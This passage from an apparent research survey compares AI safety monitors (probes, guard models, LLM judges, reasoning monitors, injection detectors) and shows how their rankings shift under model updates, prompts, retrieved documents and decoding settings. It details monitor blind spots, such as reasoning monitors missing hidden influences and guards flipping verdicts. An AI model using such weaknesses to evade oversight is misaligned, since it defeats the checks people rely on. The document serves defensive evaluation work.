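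Rankings can also reverse when AUROC barely changes. Suppose a prompt classifier catches 37% of the harmful prompts in Shire and Kim's Mistral test at 1% false positives. It would rank below the probe before the update, when the probe catches 39.6%, and above it afterwards, when the probe catches 35.1% with a new threshold. If the developer kept the old threshold, the probe would catch 79.1% and appear much better than the classifier, but only because it flags 15% of harmless prompts.

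### A probe and a text classifier before and after an update

Tsatsos trained probes and a simple text classifier on XSTest and found that their ranking did not reverse after model updates. Each base model had two successors, its developer's chat version and a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text generated with its R1 model. The text classifier, which scores a prompt by the short character sequences it contains, had an AUROC of 0.728 on held-out XSTest prompts. The probes scored between 0.872 and 0.941 on the same prompts, before and after the updates.

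Tsatsos also tested both on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The text classifier's AUROC there was 0.640. The probes scored higher on every model:

| Base model | Probe on the base model | Frozen probe on the distilled model | Frozen probe on the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
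| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.851 |

The probe stayed ahead in all 16 comparisons across the two test sets. The smallest lead, 0.03 on the Llama base model, was within the margin of error, but it grew after both updates.

This is limited evidence that rankings hold after an update, because the text classifier was weak and the probes mostly led it by wide margins. A stronger text classifier might have given a different result. On XSTest, distillation lowered the Llama probe's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.897, so a text classifier at 0.90 would have gone from slightly behind the probe to slightly ahead of it, though a difference that small could be chance.

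The probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models, even though their AUROCs stayed about the same. At the default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled ones. The text classifier's false-alarm rate would not have changed.

### Probes designed to move between models

Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes portable by replacing the raw activations with angles. They chose several hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and measured the angle between a new input's activation vector, u, and each anchor's vector, v:

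angle = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)).

If an input's vector is 30 degrees from one anchor and 60 degrees from another, rotating all the vectors together changes the activations but leaves both angles the same. With 300 anchors, the probe takes 300 numbers as input, whatever the size of the model. A local anchored probe measures the angles at one layer, while a global one first joins the activations from many layers into a single long vector.

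A developer can use a global probe on another model by running the anchors through that model, with no new labels. The researchers tested this on a safety task in which the probe predicts whether Llama Guard will label a model's response unsafe. On two sets of prompts, probes trained on the monitored model had average AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875. Probes from other models reached 0.864 and 0.836 when the researchers used the source that transferred best to the other models in the pool. The drop in performance was larger when they measured the detection rate at 10% false positives.

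Another task was to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. A probe transferred from another model scored 0.780, about the same as a standard probe trained on the model itself (0.779). But on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a probe transferred by the same method scored 0.524, close to chance, while one trained on GPT-OSS scored 0.787.

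Bakker and Louizos also compared three kinds of probe after updates to the same model. These are the changes in AUROC on XSTest, with 512 training examples for each fine-tuning update:

| Model and update | Standard probe | Global anchored probe | Local anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit quantization | −0.036 | −0.003 | −0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | −0.080 | −0.036 | −0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | −0.098 | −0.033 | −0.071 |
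| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | −0.051 | −0.004 | −0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | −0.058 | −0.012 | −0.075 |

The global anchored probe performed at least as well as the standard one before the updates and lost less performance after every update, so it stayed ahead. Its advantage may come partly from combining six layers, since the figures for the other two types are averages over probes that each read one layer.

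The order of the standard and local anchored probes is less certain. The researchers also ran the fine-tuning updates with 256 examples. On the 7B model, the local probe lost 0.014 to 0.049 more than the standard probe in all four fine-tuning tests. On the 3B model, it lost 0.019 to 0.040 less in all four. If the two probes performed similarly before fine-tuning, the update could put the standard probe ahead on the 7B model and the local probe ahead on the 3B model.

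## Guard models, judges and reasoning monitors under different instructions

Guard models and judges don't read the monitored model's activations, but they are language models with their own versions, prompts and decoding settings. These can change even if the monitored system stays the same.

### Twelve prompts for one judge

Safety benchmarks often use a judge to decide which responses are harmful, then rank models by their share of harmful responses. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested how much this ranking depends on the judge's prompt. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, also served as the judge, labelling every response under each of 12 prompts.

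Zhang told the judge to check a response claim by claim in half of the prompts and to assess it as a whole in the other half. Some prompts gave the judge a persona, such as a senior safety evaluator, while others just stated the task. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

The prompt had a large effect on the measured rates. DeepSeek V3's share of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. On average, a model's rate varied by 13.4 percentage points across all 12 prompts, and by up to 10.8 points between three wordings of the same instructions.

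The ranking of the six models changed much less, because a stricter prompt raises most models' harmful rates together. The mean Kendall's tau between prompts was 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.96, so about 5.5% of pairs of models switched order. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it.

The reversals were among models in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 changed order in 83.6% of bootstrap samples, and Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet in 67.9%. These figures overstate how common the reversals are, because a sample counts if the two models' order under even one of the 12 prompts differs from their order under the rest. In Zhang's results, Sonnet has a higher harmful rate than GLM-5 under only two prompts, by at most 1.8 points.

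Most of the variation came from copyright cases, where the harmful rate differed by 39.6 points between the strictest and most lenient prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points. Zhang suggests that these cases are open to interpretation, for example when a response paraphrases a protected text. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares six judges in six languages and also finds that they are less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced kinds of harm.

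### What this means for comparing judges

Zhang's tau of 0.89 compares rankings of the judged models, not of the judges. The study shows how the prompt can distort a comparison of judges, but it has no human labels to show which prompt or judge is most accurate. In a second test, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judge models. The last column below averages Sonnet's rates on the same prompts in the main test.

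| Prompts | Judge in the second test | Responses judged harmful | Judged harmful by Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, first two wordings | Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Whole response, first two wordings | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Third wording of every kind | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

In the second test, Sonnet is the strictest of the three judges when all of them use the same prompts. When Sonnet's prompts differ from the others', it looks the most lenient and GLM-5 looks the strictest. That order came from the prompts, so a fair comparison has to give every judge the same ones.

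With three judge models, the mean tau between rankings of the six judged models fell to 0.74, so about 13% of model pairs switched order. The judge and the wording changed together, so this result doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the judge model.

Disagreement between a judge's labels under different prompts also matters when researchers use those labels to test other detectors. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B judge labelled about 2.46 million outputs under three prompts, and all three labels agreed for only 75.1% of them.

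### Five monitors reading the same reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tested whether a judge that reads a model's reasoning can tell when an irrelevant detail has changed the model's answer. For example, a user choosing between two flights might mention that one airline has faced criticism for its labor practices. In the implicit version, the user mentions this only in passing, while in the explicit version the user tells the model to act on the detail and hide that it did so.

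The researchers collected cases from seven models in which the answer had changed, then gave the same reasoning to five monitors. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the standard prompt. GPT-5 also used two other prompts. The "freeform" prompt asks for a step-by-step analysis without giving detailed criteria, and the "evidence" prompt requires GPT-5 to quote relevant passages first and judge only from those. The table gives the percentage of cases each monitor caught.

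| Task and version | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, freeform | GPT-5, evidence | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two, implicit | 16 | 13 | 13 | 23 | 4 | 27 |
| Choice of two, explicit | 62 | 63 | 83 | 68 | 51 | 88 |
| Multiple choice, implicit | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 21 |
| Multiple choice, explicit | 60 | 56 | 60 | 59 | 58 | 62 |
| Coding, implicit | 93 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 79 | 95 |
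| Coding, explicit | 94 | 89 | 96 | 65 | 44 | 96 |

Every monitor misses most of the implicit influence in the first and third rows, so the result doesn't depend on one judge or prompt. The monitors also miss mostly the same cases. If their misses were independent, at least one monitor would catch 53% of the cases in the first row and 63% in the third, but the actual figures are 27% and 21%. This is probably because the reasoning often doesn't mention the detail, which limits how much combining such monitors can help. Coding is the exception, because the reasoning there usually mentions the detail.

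The order of the monitors is less stable. The freeform prompt leads on the first row, 10 points ahead of Gemini, but trails Gemini by 15 on the second and 31 on the last. However, these detection rates don't come with matched false-alarm rates.

Instructions to the monitored model can matter as much as the choice of monitor. Duzan and Stickland added a system prompt telling the models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing, as a developer might to reduce bias. Detection of implicit influence on choices between two options fell from 16% to 5%, although the remarks changed the models' answers almost as often as before.

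### Guard models given retrieved documents

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection and adds the results to the user's question. If a guard model checks the combined text, harmless documents can change its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 6,795 harmful questions and five Wikipedia passages per question. It tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose GPT-oss models prompted to act as guards.

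The documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on average when the guards checked questions, and 8.4% when they checked responses. On harmful questions, 72% of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, compared with 33% on harmless questions. This suggests that ordinary encyclopedia text pushes verdicts towards "safe".

The guards' stability ranking depends on whether they are checking questions or responses. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable on questions but the least stable on responses. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on harmful questions, changing 24% of its verdicts, but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on responses. It also changed the fewest verdicts on harmless questions. The number of documents had little effect on the ranking for responses, and a different search method mainly changed the position of GPT-oss-120B.

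A guard's stability also depends on which model wrote the response. When She et al. had eight models answer the same questions, Gemma-7B's responses led to the fewest changed verdicts for Llama Guard 2 and 4, but the most for GPT-oss-20B. Replacing the monitored model could therefore change which guard is most stable, even if the guards stay the same.

The most stable guard isn't necessarily the most accurate. Llama Guard 3 changed its verdicts more often than Llama Guard 4, but most of its changes were corrections. The researchers checked 30 changed verdicts per guard on responses to harmful questions and found that 33% of Llama Guard 3's changes were mistakes, compared with 80% of Llama Guard 4's.

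Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five guards on questions and for all five on responses. But for four of the five, a larger share of the changes on questions were mistakes. More reasoning reduced GPT-oss-120B's changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on responses.

### Prompt templates and the order of the rules

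Guard models also differ in how much they depend on the template they were trained with. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guard models on 1,445 prompts under seven templates. Accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B and by 20.7 points for ShieldGemma-2B. Giving every guard the same template can therefore look fair but put some at a large disadvantage. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) similarly found that instructions that wrongly described the task of checking a response changed about 30% of WildGuard's verdicts, compared with 6% for LLaDA-Guard, a newer guard.

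Some guards take their safety rules from the prompt, so that each company can write its own. The order of these rules shouldn't matter, but Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, found that it can reverse a ranking. They compared accuracy on GuardSet-X, a test of whether text breaks the supplied rules, with the original order and with an average over three orderings:

| Model | Original order | Average over three orderings |
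|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.25% | 77.68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% |

DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply the rules it is given, goes from 4.4 points ahead of Qwen3-4B-Thinking to 3.5 points behind. The test set has 2,000 examples, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

Another test suggests why. The researchers deleted only the rule that each unsafe example broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B-Thinking switched to "safe" in 82% of cases and DynaGuard-8B in 36%, so DynaGuard's verdicts seem to depend less on the rules in the prompt.

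How borderline cases are counted also affects the comparison. Qwen3Guard can label an input "Controversial", and the developer decides whether to count that label as unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), counting it as unsafe fits the Aegis benchmark's strict policy, but policies differ between benchmarks and between guard models.

### Temperature and token limits

Li and colleagues also tested whether random decoding could change their ranking. They ran five guards at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds each. One of the five was their own guard, LPG, which does most of its reasoning in its activations and writes only a short verdict.

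In the main test, LPG led the other four by at least 15.85 points on GuardSet-X and 7.18 on DynaBench, a harder benchmark with longer lists of rules. The 95% intervals over the 15 runs were at most ±1.34 points, so LPG stayed first. Qwen3-4B-Thinking varied most, because it writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. Even its standard deviation of 2.65 points is too small for the gap to have closed at any of the three temperatures.

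Smaller gaps are less reliable. DynaGuard-4B leads GuardReasoner-3B by only 0.74 points on DynaBench, less than the 0.93-point margin on GuardReasoner's average. The sweep also left out DynaGuard-8B, which was 0.37 points behind LPG on DynaBench, so it tested LPG's lead only against guards that LPG had beaten comfortably.

General-purpose models prompted to act as judges were also fairly steady when the temperature changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested five of them at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 1.0, and detection varied by at most 7 points. That could reorder judges with similar scores, but it is small compared with the differences between judges. In a larger comparison of 19 judges, detection ranged from 49% to 96%.

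A limit on reply length can reduce performance far more. Leong asked o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro for risk scores on 100 prompts, with a limit of 16 tokens per reply. All three used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no scores. With 500 tokens, each had an AUROC of 1.000. A weaker judge that answers without reasoning would therefore rank above all three at the lower limit.

The software around the judge determines whether a missing score counts as safe or unsafe. Leong's first screening counted empty replies as unsafe, which made 12 of 31 models appear to flag everything. Counting empty replies as safe would instead let every attack through.

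A developer who tests mainly harmless prompts can miss the problem at intermediate token limits. On o3, half of the harmless prompts received a score at a limit of 46 tokens, but the limit had to be 117 for half of the harmful prompts with an attack suffix to receive one. At 80 tokens, nearly all the harmless prompts would receive a score, compared with 13% of the harmful ones.

### Which changes affected the order

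Temperature changed rankings least, probably because many guards write only a few words, which leaves little room for randomness. Rewording one judge's prompt mostly preserved the ranking of the models it judged. Changing the order of the rules, the task or the text to be checked reversed the ranking of detectors. The strongest evidence is the reversal between DynaGuard-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, because their accuracy was measured against known labels. The reversals among guards given retrieved documents were in stability, and those among the five reasoning monitors were in detection rates compared without matching false-alarm rates, so neither shows that a different detector became the better choice.

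## What makes rankings change, and what stays stable

Rankings changed much more in some of the seven cases than in others. This table gives one or two comparisons from each case. Most of these comparisons show a clear change, so the table doesn't indicate how often rankings change in general.

| Case | What varied | Detectors | Kendall's tau | What moved | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty scores | Task or model | 46 | 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks, 0.30 to 0.71 between models | Eccentricity beats AttentionScore on short questions and loses on summaries | Density scores stay near the bottom |
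| Sampling temperature | 0.1 or 1.0 | 6 | 0.33 | Self-verification falls from first to fifth | Length-normalized entropy stays last |
| Machine-written text | Top-p 0.96 or temperature 0.8 | 6 | 0.33 | DetectGPT falls from third to last | Fast-DetectGPT stays first |
| Prompt injection | Benchmark | 15 | 0.01 to 0.31 for detection, 0.67 for false alarms | Prismor and Sheltron trade places | Horizon-Labs leads both agent benchmarks |
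| Lie probes | Same or separate prompts for true and false answers | 10 | 0.07 on two models, 0.42 on a third | Did-You-Lie falls from first to last on Gemma 4 | The new probe scores at least 0.96 on Llama and Gemma 4 |
| Frozen probes | Model update | **Scores only** (order measured for one pair) | None | AUROC after fine-tuning, false-positive rates | AUROC after quantization; a probe stays ahead of a text classifier |
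| Guards and judges | Order of the rules, or the judge's prompt | 4 guards; 1 judge | 0.67 for the guards; 0.89 for the **judged models**, not detectors | DynaGuard-8B loses its lead | DeepSeek V3 has the highest harmful rate under every prompt |

The tau values are only roughly comparable because the rankings differ in size. Six detectors form 15 pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau by 0.13. The 45 uncertainty scores with complete results form 990 pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau by 0.002.

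### When a change of conditions reverses an order

The score of detector d under configuration c can be written as a sum of five parts:

s(d,c) = mean + detector effect(d) + configuration effect(c) + interaction(d,c) + noise.

The mean covers all detectors and configurations. The detector effect is how much better or worse than average a detector does overall, and the configuration effect is how much easier or harder a configuration is for all detectors. The interaction is what one detector gains or loses under one configuration beyond those two effects.

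Subtracting detector B's score from detector A's under the same configuration gives

s(A,c) − s(B,c) = average gap + difference in interactions + difference in noise.

The mean and the configuration effect are the same for both detectors, so they cancel in the difference between their scores. A benchmark that lowers every detector's score by 20 points therefore changes no ranks. With two configurations, the difference in interactions has the same size in both but opposite signs. Noise aside, the order reverses only if that difference is larger than the average gap between the detectors.

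Three pairs of detectors from Liu's tests show the possible outcomes. The figures are in percentage points of detection at a 1% false positive rate, and the last column is half the difference between the two gaps.

| Pair | Gap on AgentDojo | Gap on tau-bench | Average gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismor minus Sheltron | +52.1 | −80.0 | −13.95 | 66.05 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) minus PIGuard | +67.3 | +5.2 | +36.25 | 31.05 |
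| Horizon-Labs minus Wolf Defender | +8.4 | +9.2 | +8.8 | 0.4 |

For Prismor and Sheltron, the interaction is 66.05, nearly five times the size of the average gap. Adding it to the average gap gives +52.1 and subtracting it gives −80.0, so the order reverses. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard also have a large interaction, but their average gap is larger, so Prompt Guard 2 stays ahead. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender both score about 17 points higher on tau-bench, so the gap between them barely changes. Their increase is almost entirely a configuration effect.

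These quantities depend on which configurations the grid contains. Adding BIPIA, where Prismor trails Sheltron by 53.2 points, increases Prismor's average deficit from 13.95 to 27.0 points.

### Separating a reversal from noise

If researchers measure each detector once per configuration, they can't separate the interaction from the noise. Suppose one detector's true AUROC is 0.0034 higher than another's, the size of SelfCheckGPT's lead over Degree of Uncertainty at a temperature of 1.0. Assume also that the measured difference has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.01. The chance that the wrong detector comes out ahead is

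Φ(−0.0034/0.01) = Φ(−0.34) = 0.37.

Two independent tests would then have different winners 46% of the time (2 × 0.37 × 0.63). A study that ran the comparison at two temperatures could report a change in ranking almost half the time, even if temperature had no effect.

The reversal between Prismor and Sheltron is much too large for that explanation. Liu reports confidence intervals for four other methods, and the widest on AgentDojo spans 48.6 points. Even if both detectors' rates were that uncertain, the 52.1-point gap would be about three standard errors from zero. When Liu repeated the AgentDojo test with five other attack templates, Prismor led by 53.0 points.

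Paired resampling helps with less obvious cases. On each draw, the researcher computes the gap between the two detectors under each configuration, then subtracts one gap from the other. If both configurations use the same questions, as is usual when only the temperature differs, the researcher uses the same resampled questions for both. If the interval for this difference excludes zero, there is evidence of an interaction, meaning that the gap depends on the configuration. Showing that the ranking flipped also requires one gap's interval to be above zero and the other's below.

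Comparing many detectors produces some false flips even under that stricter test. Agnimo and colleagues used 1,000 shared draws for the paired intervals in their length analysis, and they warn that each interval describes only its own comparison. If all 45 scores were equally good, a given pair would have a 0.125% chance of appearing to flip between two independent tests (2 × 0.025 × 0.025). That gives about one false flip across 990 pairs, compared with about 495 if every change of sign counted.

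Resampling the test cases doesn't capture the variation from new answers and retraining, so researchers also need to repeat runs with different seeds. Zhang's intervals, for example, omit this variation because each model answered each request only once. Duan repeated the fine-tuning, and separately trained safety adapters damaged the frozen probes to a similar degree, so a single unusual training run doesn't explain the losses.

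A ranking can also change substantially when only the sample changes. When Natarajan and colleagues split each of their deception datasets in half, the Spearman correlation between the two halves' rankings of the 16 probes averaged 0.69. It was 0.99 on a dataset of instructed lies but 0.20 on one where most probes did badly. A correlation of 0.6 between two datasets would therefore not be strong evidence that different probes work better on each. Rankings from half a dataset are noisier than rankings from all of it, so these figures somewhat overstate the noise in a full test.

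### Five causes of an interaction

An interaction arises when a change of conditions helps or hurts one detector more than another. There are five main reasons for this in the seven cases:

- The signal that a detector relies on disappears or changes direction.
- The definition of an error changes.
- The inputs stop resembling the detector's training data.
- The monitored model's internal representations move.
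- The metric gives different weight to different errors.

| Case | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty scores | Signal | Definition of an error |
| Sampling temperature | Signal | None clearly shown |
| Machine-written text | Signal | Training data, for trained classifiers; metric, for the rule with two thresholds |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Training data | Metric |
| Lie probes | Training data | Definition of an error; signal, for judges that read reasoning |
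| Frozen probes | Representations | Metric, when the old threshold stays in place |
| Guards and judges | Training data, for guards | Definition of an error, for judges; signal, when the reasoning omits an influence |

These assignments are partly interpretation, because few of the studies changed one factor at a time. The evidence is weakest for guard models, whose developers seldom publish enough about the training data.

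Detectors that use the same signal tend to get better or worse together. Agnimo and colleagues measured how similarly their best uncertainty scores rank the same answers. Sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and CocoaMSP all build on token probabilities, and their correlations with one another averaged at least 0.78. AttentionScore correlates more with answer length (0.61), and Eccentricity correlates only weakly with any of the others. The largest reversals are between these groups. From PreciseWikiQA to RAGTruth, the gap between Eccentricity and AttentionScore changes by 0.44, compared with about 0.04 for the gap between sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability.

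**The definition of an error.** When the definition of an error changes, the agreement between the old and new labels is a poor guide to how much the ranking will change. On LongWiki, Agnimo and colleagues judged answers only by the share of claims that were supported, then only by the number of supported claims. For Llama-2-13B, 1,262 of 1,999 answers were errors under the first rule and 1,879 were errors under the second. The two sets of labels agreed little better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the rankings of the 45 scores had a correlation of 0.96. On RAGTruth, however, the ranking partly reversed between two types of error when the researchers measured how much of each answer was wrong.

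**Training data.** A detector may fail because the signal is missing or because it was trained to detect something else. To distinguish these causes, Natarajan and colleagues trained a new probe on 80% of each deception dataset and tested it on the rest. These probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, compared with an average of 0.689 for the standard probe. The activations therefore contained something that separated honest replies from deceptive ones, although it may have been a cue specific to each dataset.

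Liu's results show a similar pattern across attack goals. PIGuard, whose training set included BIPIA inputs, caught 93% of the injections that gave the model an unrelated, harmless task. The next best detector caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. A benchmark with more of these attacks would widen PIGuard's lead.

When an update changes a model's activations, probes that read them differently lose different amounts of performance. In Bakker and Louizos's tests on Qwen2.5-3B, for example, QLoRA shifted the gap between the global anchored probe and the standard probe by 0.065 in the anchored probe's favor. The ranking did not flip because the anchored probe was already at least as good.

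The losses tend to occur in the same combinations of task and layer under different kinds of fine-tuning. Duan found that of the combinations that lost at least 0.05 after either LoRA or QLoRA, about three-quarters lost that much after both.

Metrics that use the whole list of scores usually produce similar rankings. Agnimo and colleagues also ranked their uncertainty scores by average precision and by how much quality improves when the most uncertain answers are removed. Across the 12 panels, these rankings had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the AUROC ranking. But detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different detection rates at 1% false positives. On AgentDojo, PIGuard has an AUROC of 0.83 and the Qwen judge has 0.90, but at 1% false positives PIGuard catches only 2.1% of injections, compared with the judge's 57.4%.

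### Testing three regularities

**Neither end of a ranking is consistently steadier.** The bottom was steadier for the uncertainty scores, where density methods usually ranked near the bottom, and in Wang and colleagues' temperature test, where the same detector came last at all four temperatures. The top was steadier in two other cases. Fast-DetectGPT stayed first under all three sampling settings while last place changed, and in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's temperature sweep the top four scores kept their ranks while two lower ones swapped.

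Liu's 15 injection detectors provide a more direct test:

| Benchmarks compared | Shared by the five best | Shared by the five worst |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and BIPIA | 1 | 3 |
| AgentDojo and tau-bench | 2 | 2 |
| BIPIA and tau-bench | 3 | 2 |

Two random groups of five would share 1.7 detectors on average, so neither end of the ranking is much more stable than chance. Wolf Defender is second on AgentDojo and twelfth on BIPIA. The interaction model suggests instead that an order holds wherever the average gaps are large compared with the interactions. Gaps that large sometimes separate bad detectors from the rest, or a very good detector from its weaker rivals.

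**Changing the task changes rankings more than changing the model does.** The tau values for the uncertainty scores support this, but two of the three models were Llama-2 chat models of different sizes, which probably made the effect of changing the model look small. The lie probes provide a rough second check. For the five probes listed earlier from von Klinski and colleagues' persona tests, tau averages 0.6 between Llama and Gemma 4 on the same test and 0.2 between the two tests on the same model. This covers only five of the ten probes and two models, so the difference could easily be smaller in the full set.

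Changing the model can affect rankings more when the new model doesn't produce the signal a detector relies on. In Cooney and colleagues' comparison, the judge ranked first on most models but last on the four that don't write out their reasoning.

**False-alarm rankings carry over better than detection rankings.** The evidence is mainly Liu's comparison of AgentDojo with tau-bench, which both contain structured tool outputs. The rank correlation (tau) between false-alarm rates on the two benchmarks is 0.67, but it is only 0.34 between AgentDojo and the ordinary text Liu also tested (software documentation, emails and web pages). DeBERTa and TF-IDF also swapped places between Shire and Kim's two sets of harmless prompts. The pattern therefore probably holds only when the harmless inputs have a similar format.

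### A comparison from industrial control

Detectors of tampering in industrial plants show similar patterns, although they don't involve language models. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 such detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on data recorded at a real sodium test facility. It applied the same seven artificial disturbances to both, scaled to each plant's normal range. The main results allow a false positive rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds.

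Detection was much worse at the real plant than in the simulator. For an artificial oscillation in flow readings, the best classical statistical detector flagged all of the altered readings in the simulator and 6% at the plant. For slow sensor drift, the better of two neural detectors fell from 100% to 10%.

The ranking carried over between the two plants better than the rates did. For the ten detectors that Blakely could rank at this threshold, tau was 0.54, with a wide 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.67, and about 22% of pairs were in opposite orders. This ranking pools four severity levels. When Blakely used only the second level, tau averaged 0.23 over five thresholds, which could be chance.

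Detector rankings changed more when the disturbance changed than when the plant did. The median tau between rankings for two disturbances in the same plant was 0.42 at the facility and 0.48 in the simulator. For the same disturbance in different plants, it was 0.60. This resembles the difference between changing the task and changing the model, but it comes from only seven disturbances and two plants.

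Blakely also reran every detector with five random seeds. At the facility, one detector's AUROC had a standard deviation as high as 0.20 for some disturbances. But identical results across seeds can be misleading. In 63 of 216 combinations of detector, disturbance and severity, the detection rate was the same for every seed because the detector caught nothing.

Change-point detection fails on some disturbances because it scores how quickly the readings change. Adding a constant to a sensor leaves that score the same, and the detector's AUROC at the facility was 0.500 for this disturbance. When the disturbance froze sensors at an abnormal value, the readings became steadier than healthy ones and the AUROC fell to about 0.44. A detector that compares the level of the readings with their normal range had an AUROC of 1.000 on the frozen sensors. Change-point detection also had an AUROC of 1.000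 on four other disturbances.

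## Choosing a monitor before deployment

A developer has to choose a monitor without knowing every condition it will run under. The developer usually knows the prompt and the agent's tools in advance, but attackers change their methods and the model's provider may release an update. The developer can list the configurations that seem likely, measure every candidate monitor in each, and apply a decision rule to the results.

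### Four decision rules

- Best in the expected configuration: choose the detector with the highest score in the configuration most like the deployment.
- Best average: choose the highest mean over all the configurations.
- Best worst case: find each detector's lowest score and choose the detector whose lowest score is highest.
- Smallest maximum regret: a detector's regret in a configuration is the best detector's score there minus its own. Choose the detector whose largest regret is smallest.

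The table applies the last three rules to three of the detectors Liu tested. Each figure is the percentage of injections the detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | AgentDojo | Tau-bench | BIPIA | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 | 73.3 | 37.7 | 57.4 |
| Sheltron | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 20.1 | 62.1 |
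| PIGuard | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 | 50.0 | 2.1 | 80.1 |

Horizon-Labs has no regret on the two agent benchmarks, and on BIPIA its regret is 95.1 − 37.7 = 57.4. All three rules choose it, and they would still do so with all 15 detectors as candidates. The result changes if the developer leaves out AgentDojo:

| Detector | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 68.9 | 37.7 | 57.4 |
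| Sheltron | 76.2 | 57.2 | 37.9 |
| PIGuard | 73.9 | 52.7 | 47.3 |

Sheltron now wins under all three rules, so the result depended on the set of benchmarks and not on the rule. If the agent's tools return text like AgentDojo's, the developer's monitor will catch a fifth of the injections instead of four-fifths.

Under the first rule, a developer would choose PIGuard for a deployment like BIPIA and Horizon-Labs for one like either agent benchmark. A developer who expects a mixture can weight the average by the expected share of each kind of attack. If some attacks resemble BIPIA's and the rest resemble AgentDojo's, PIGuard catches more attacks than Horizon-Labs only when the BIPIA share exceeds 80.1/(80.1 + 57.4), or 58%.

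Even that figure favors PIGuard, whose training data included BIPIA inputs. PIGuard's BIPIA score also inflates the other detectors' regret. If PIGuard is excluded, the best BIPIA score is Sheltron's 57.2, and Horizon-Labs' maximum regret falls from 57.4 to 19.5, although Horizon-Labs catches the same injections.

These rules can lead to different choices. In Wang and colleagues' temperature test, effective rank has the highest average AUROC (0.718) and the smallest maximum regret (0.026), but self-verification has the highest worst-case AUROC (0.664, against 0.644 for effective rank). Both detectors do worst at a temperature of 2.0, so that setting alone determines the worst-case choice, even though few deployed systems use it. Regret is less sensitive to a configuration that is hard for every detector, because it compares each detector's score with the best score any detector gets in that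 configuration.

### The cost of misses and false alarms

Comparing detectors at 1% false positives assumes that 1% is an acceptable rate. To check this, a developer can estimate the total cost of errors:

expected cost = attacks × miss rate × cost of a miss + harmless items × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 harmless items and 10 containing injections each day. Detector A catches 80% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items. Detector B catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Each day, A misses two attacks and raises 1,000 false alarms, while B misses four and raises 100. A is the better choice only if missing one attack is worse than raising 450 false alarms.

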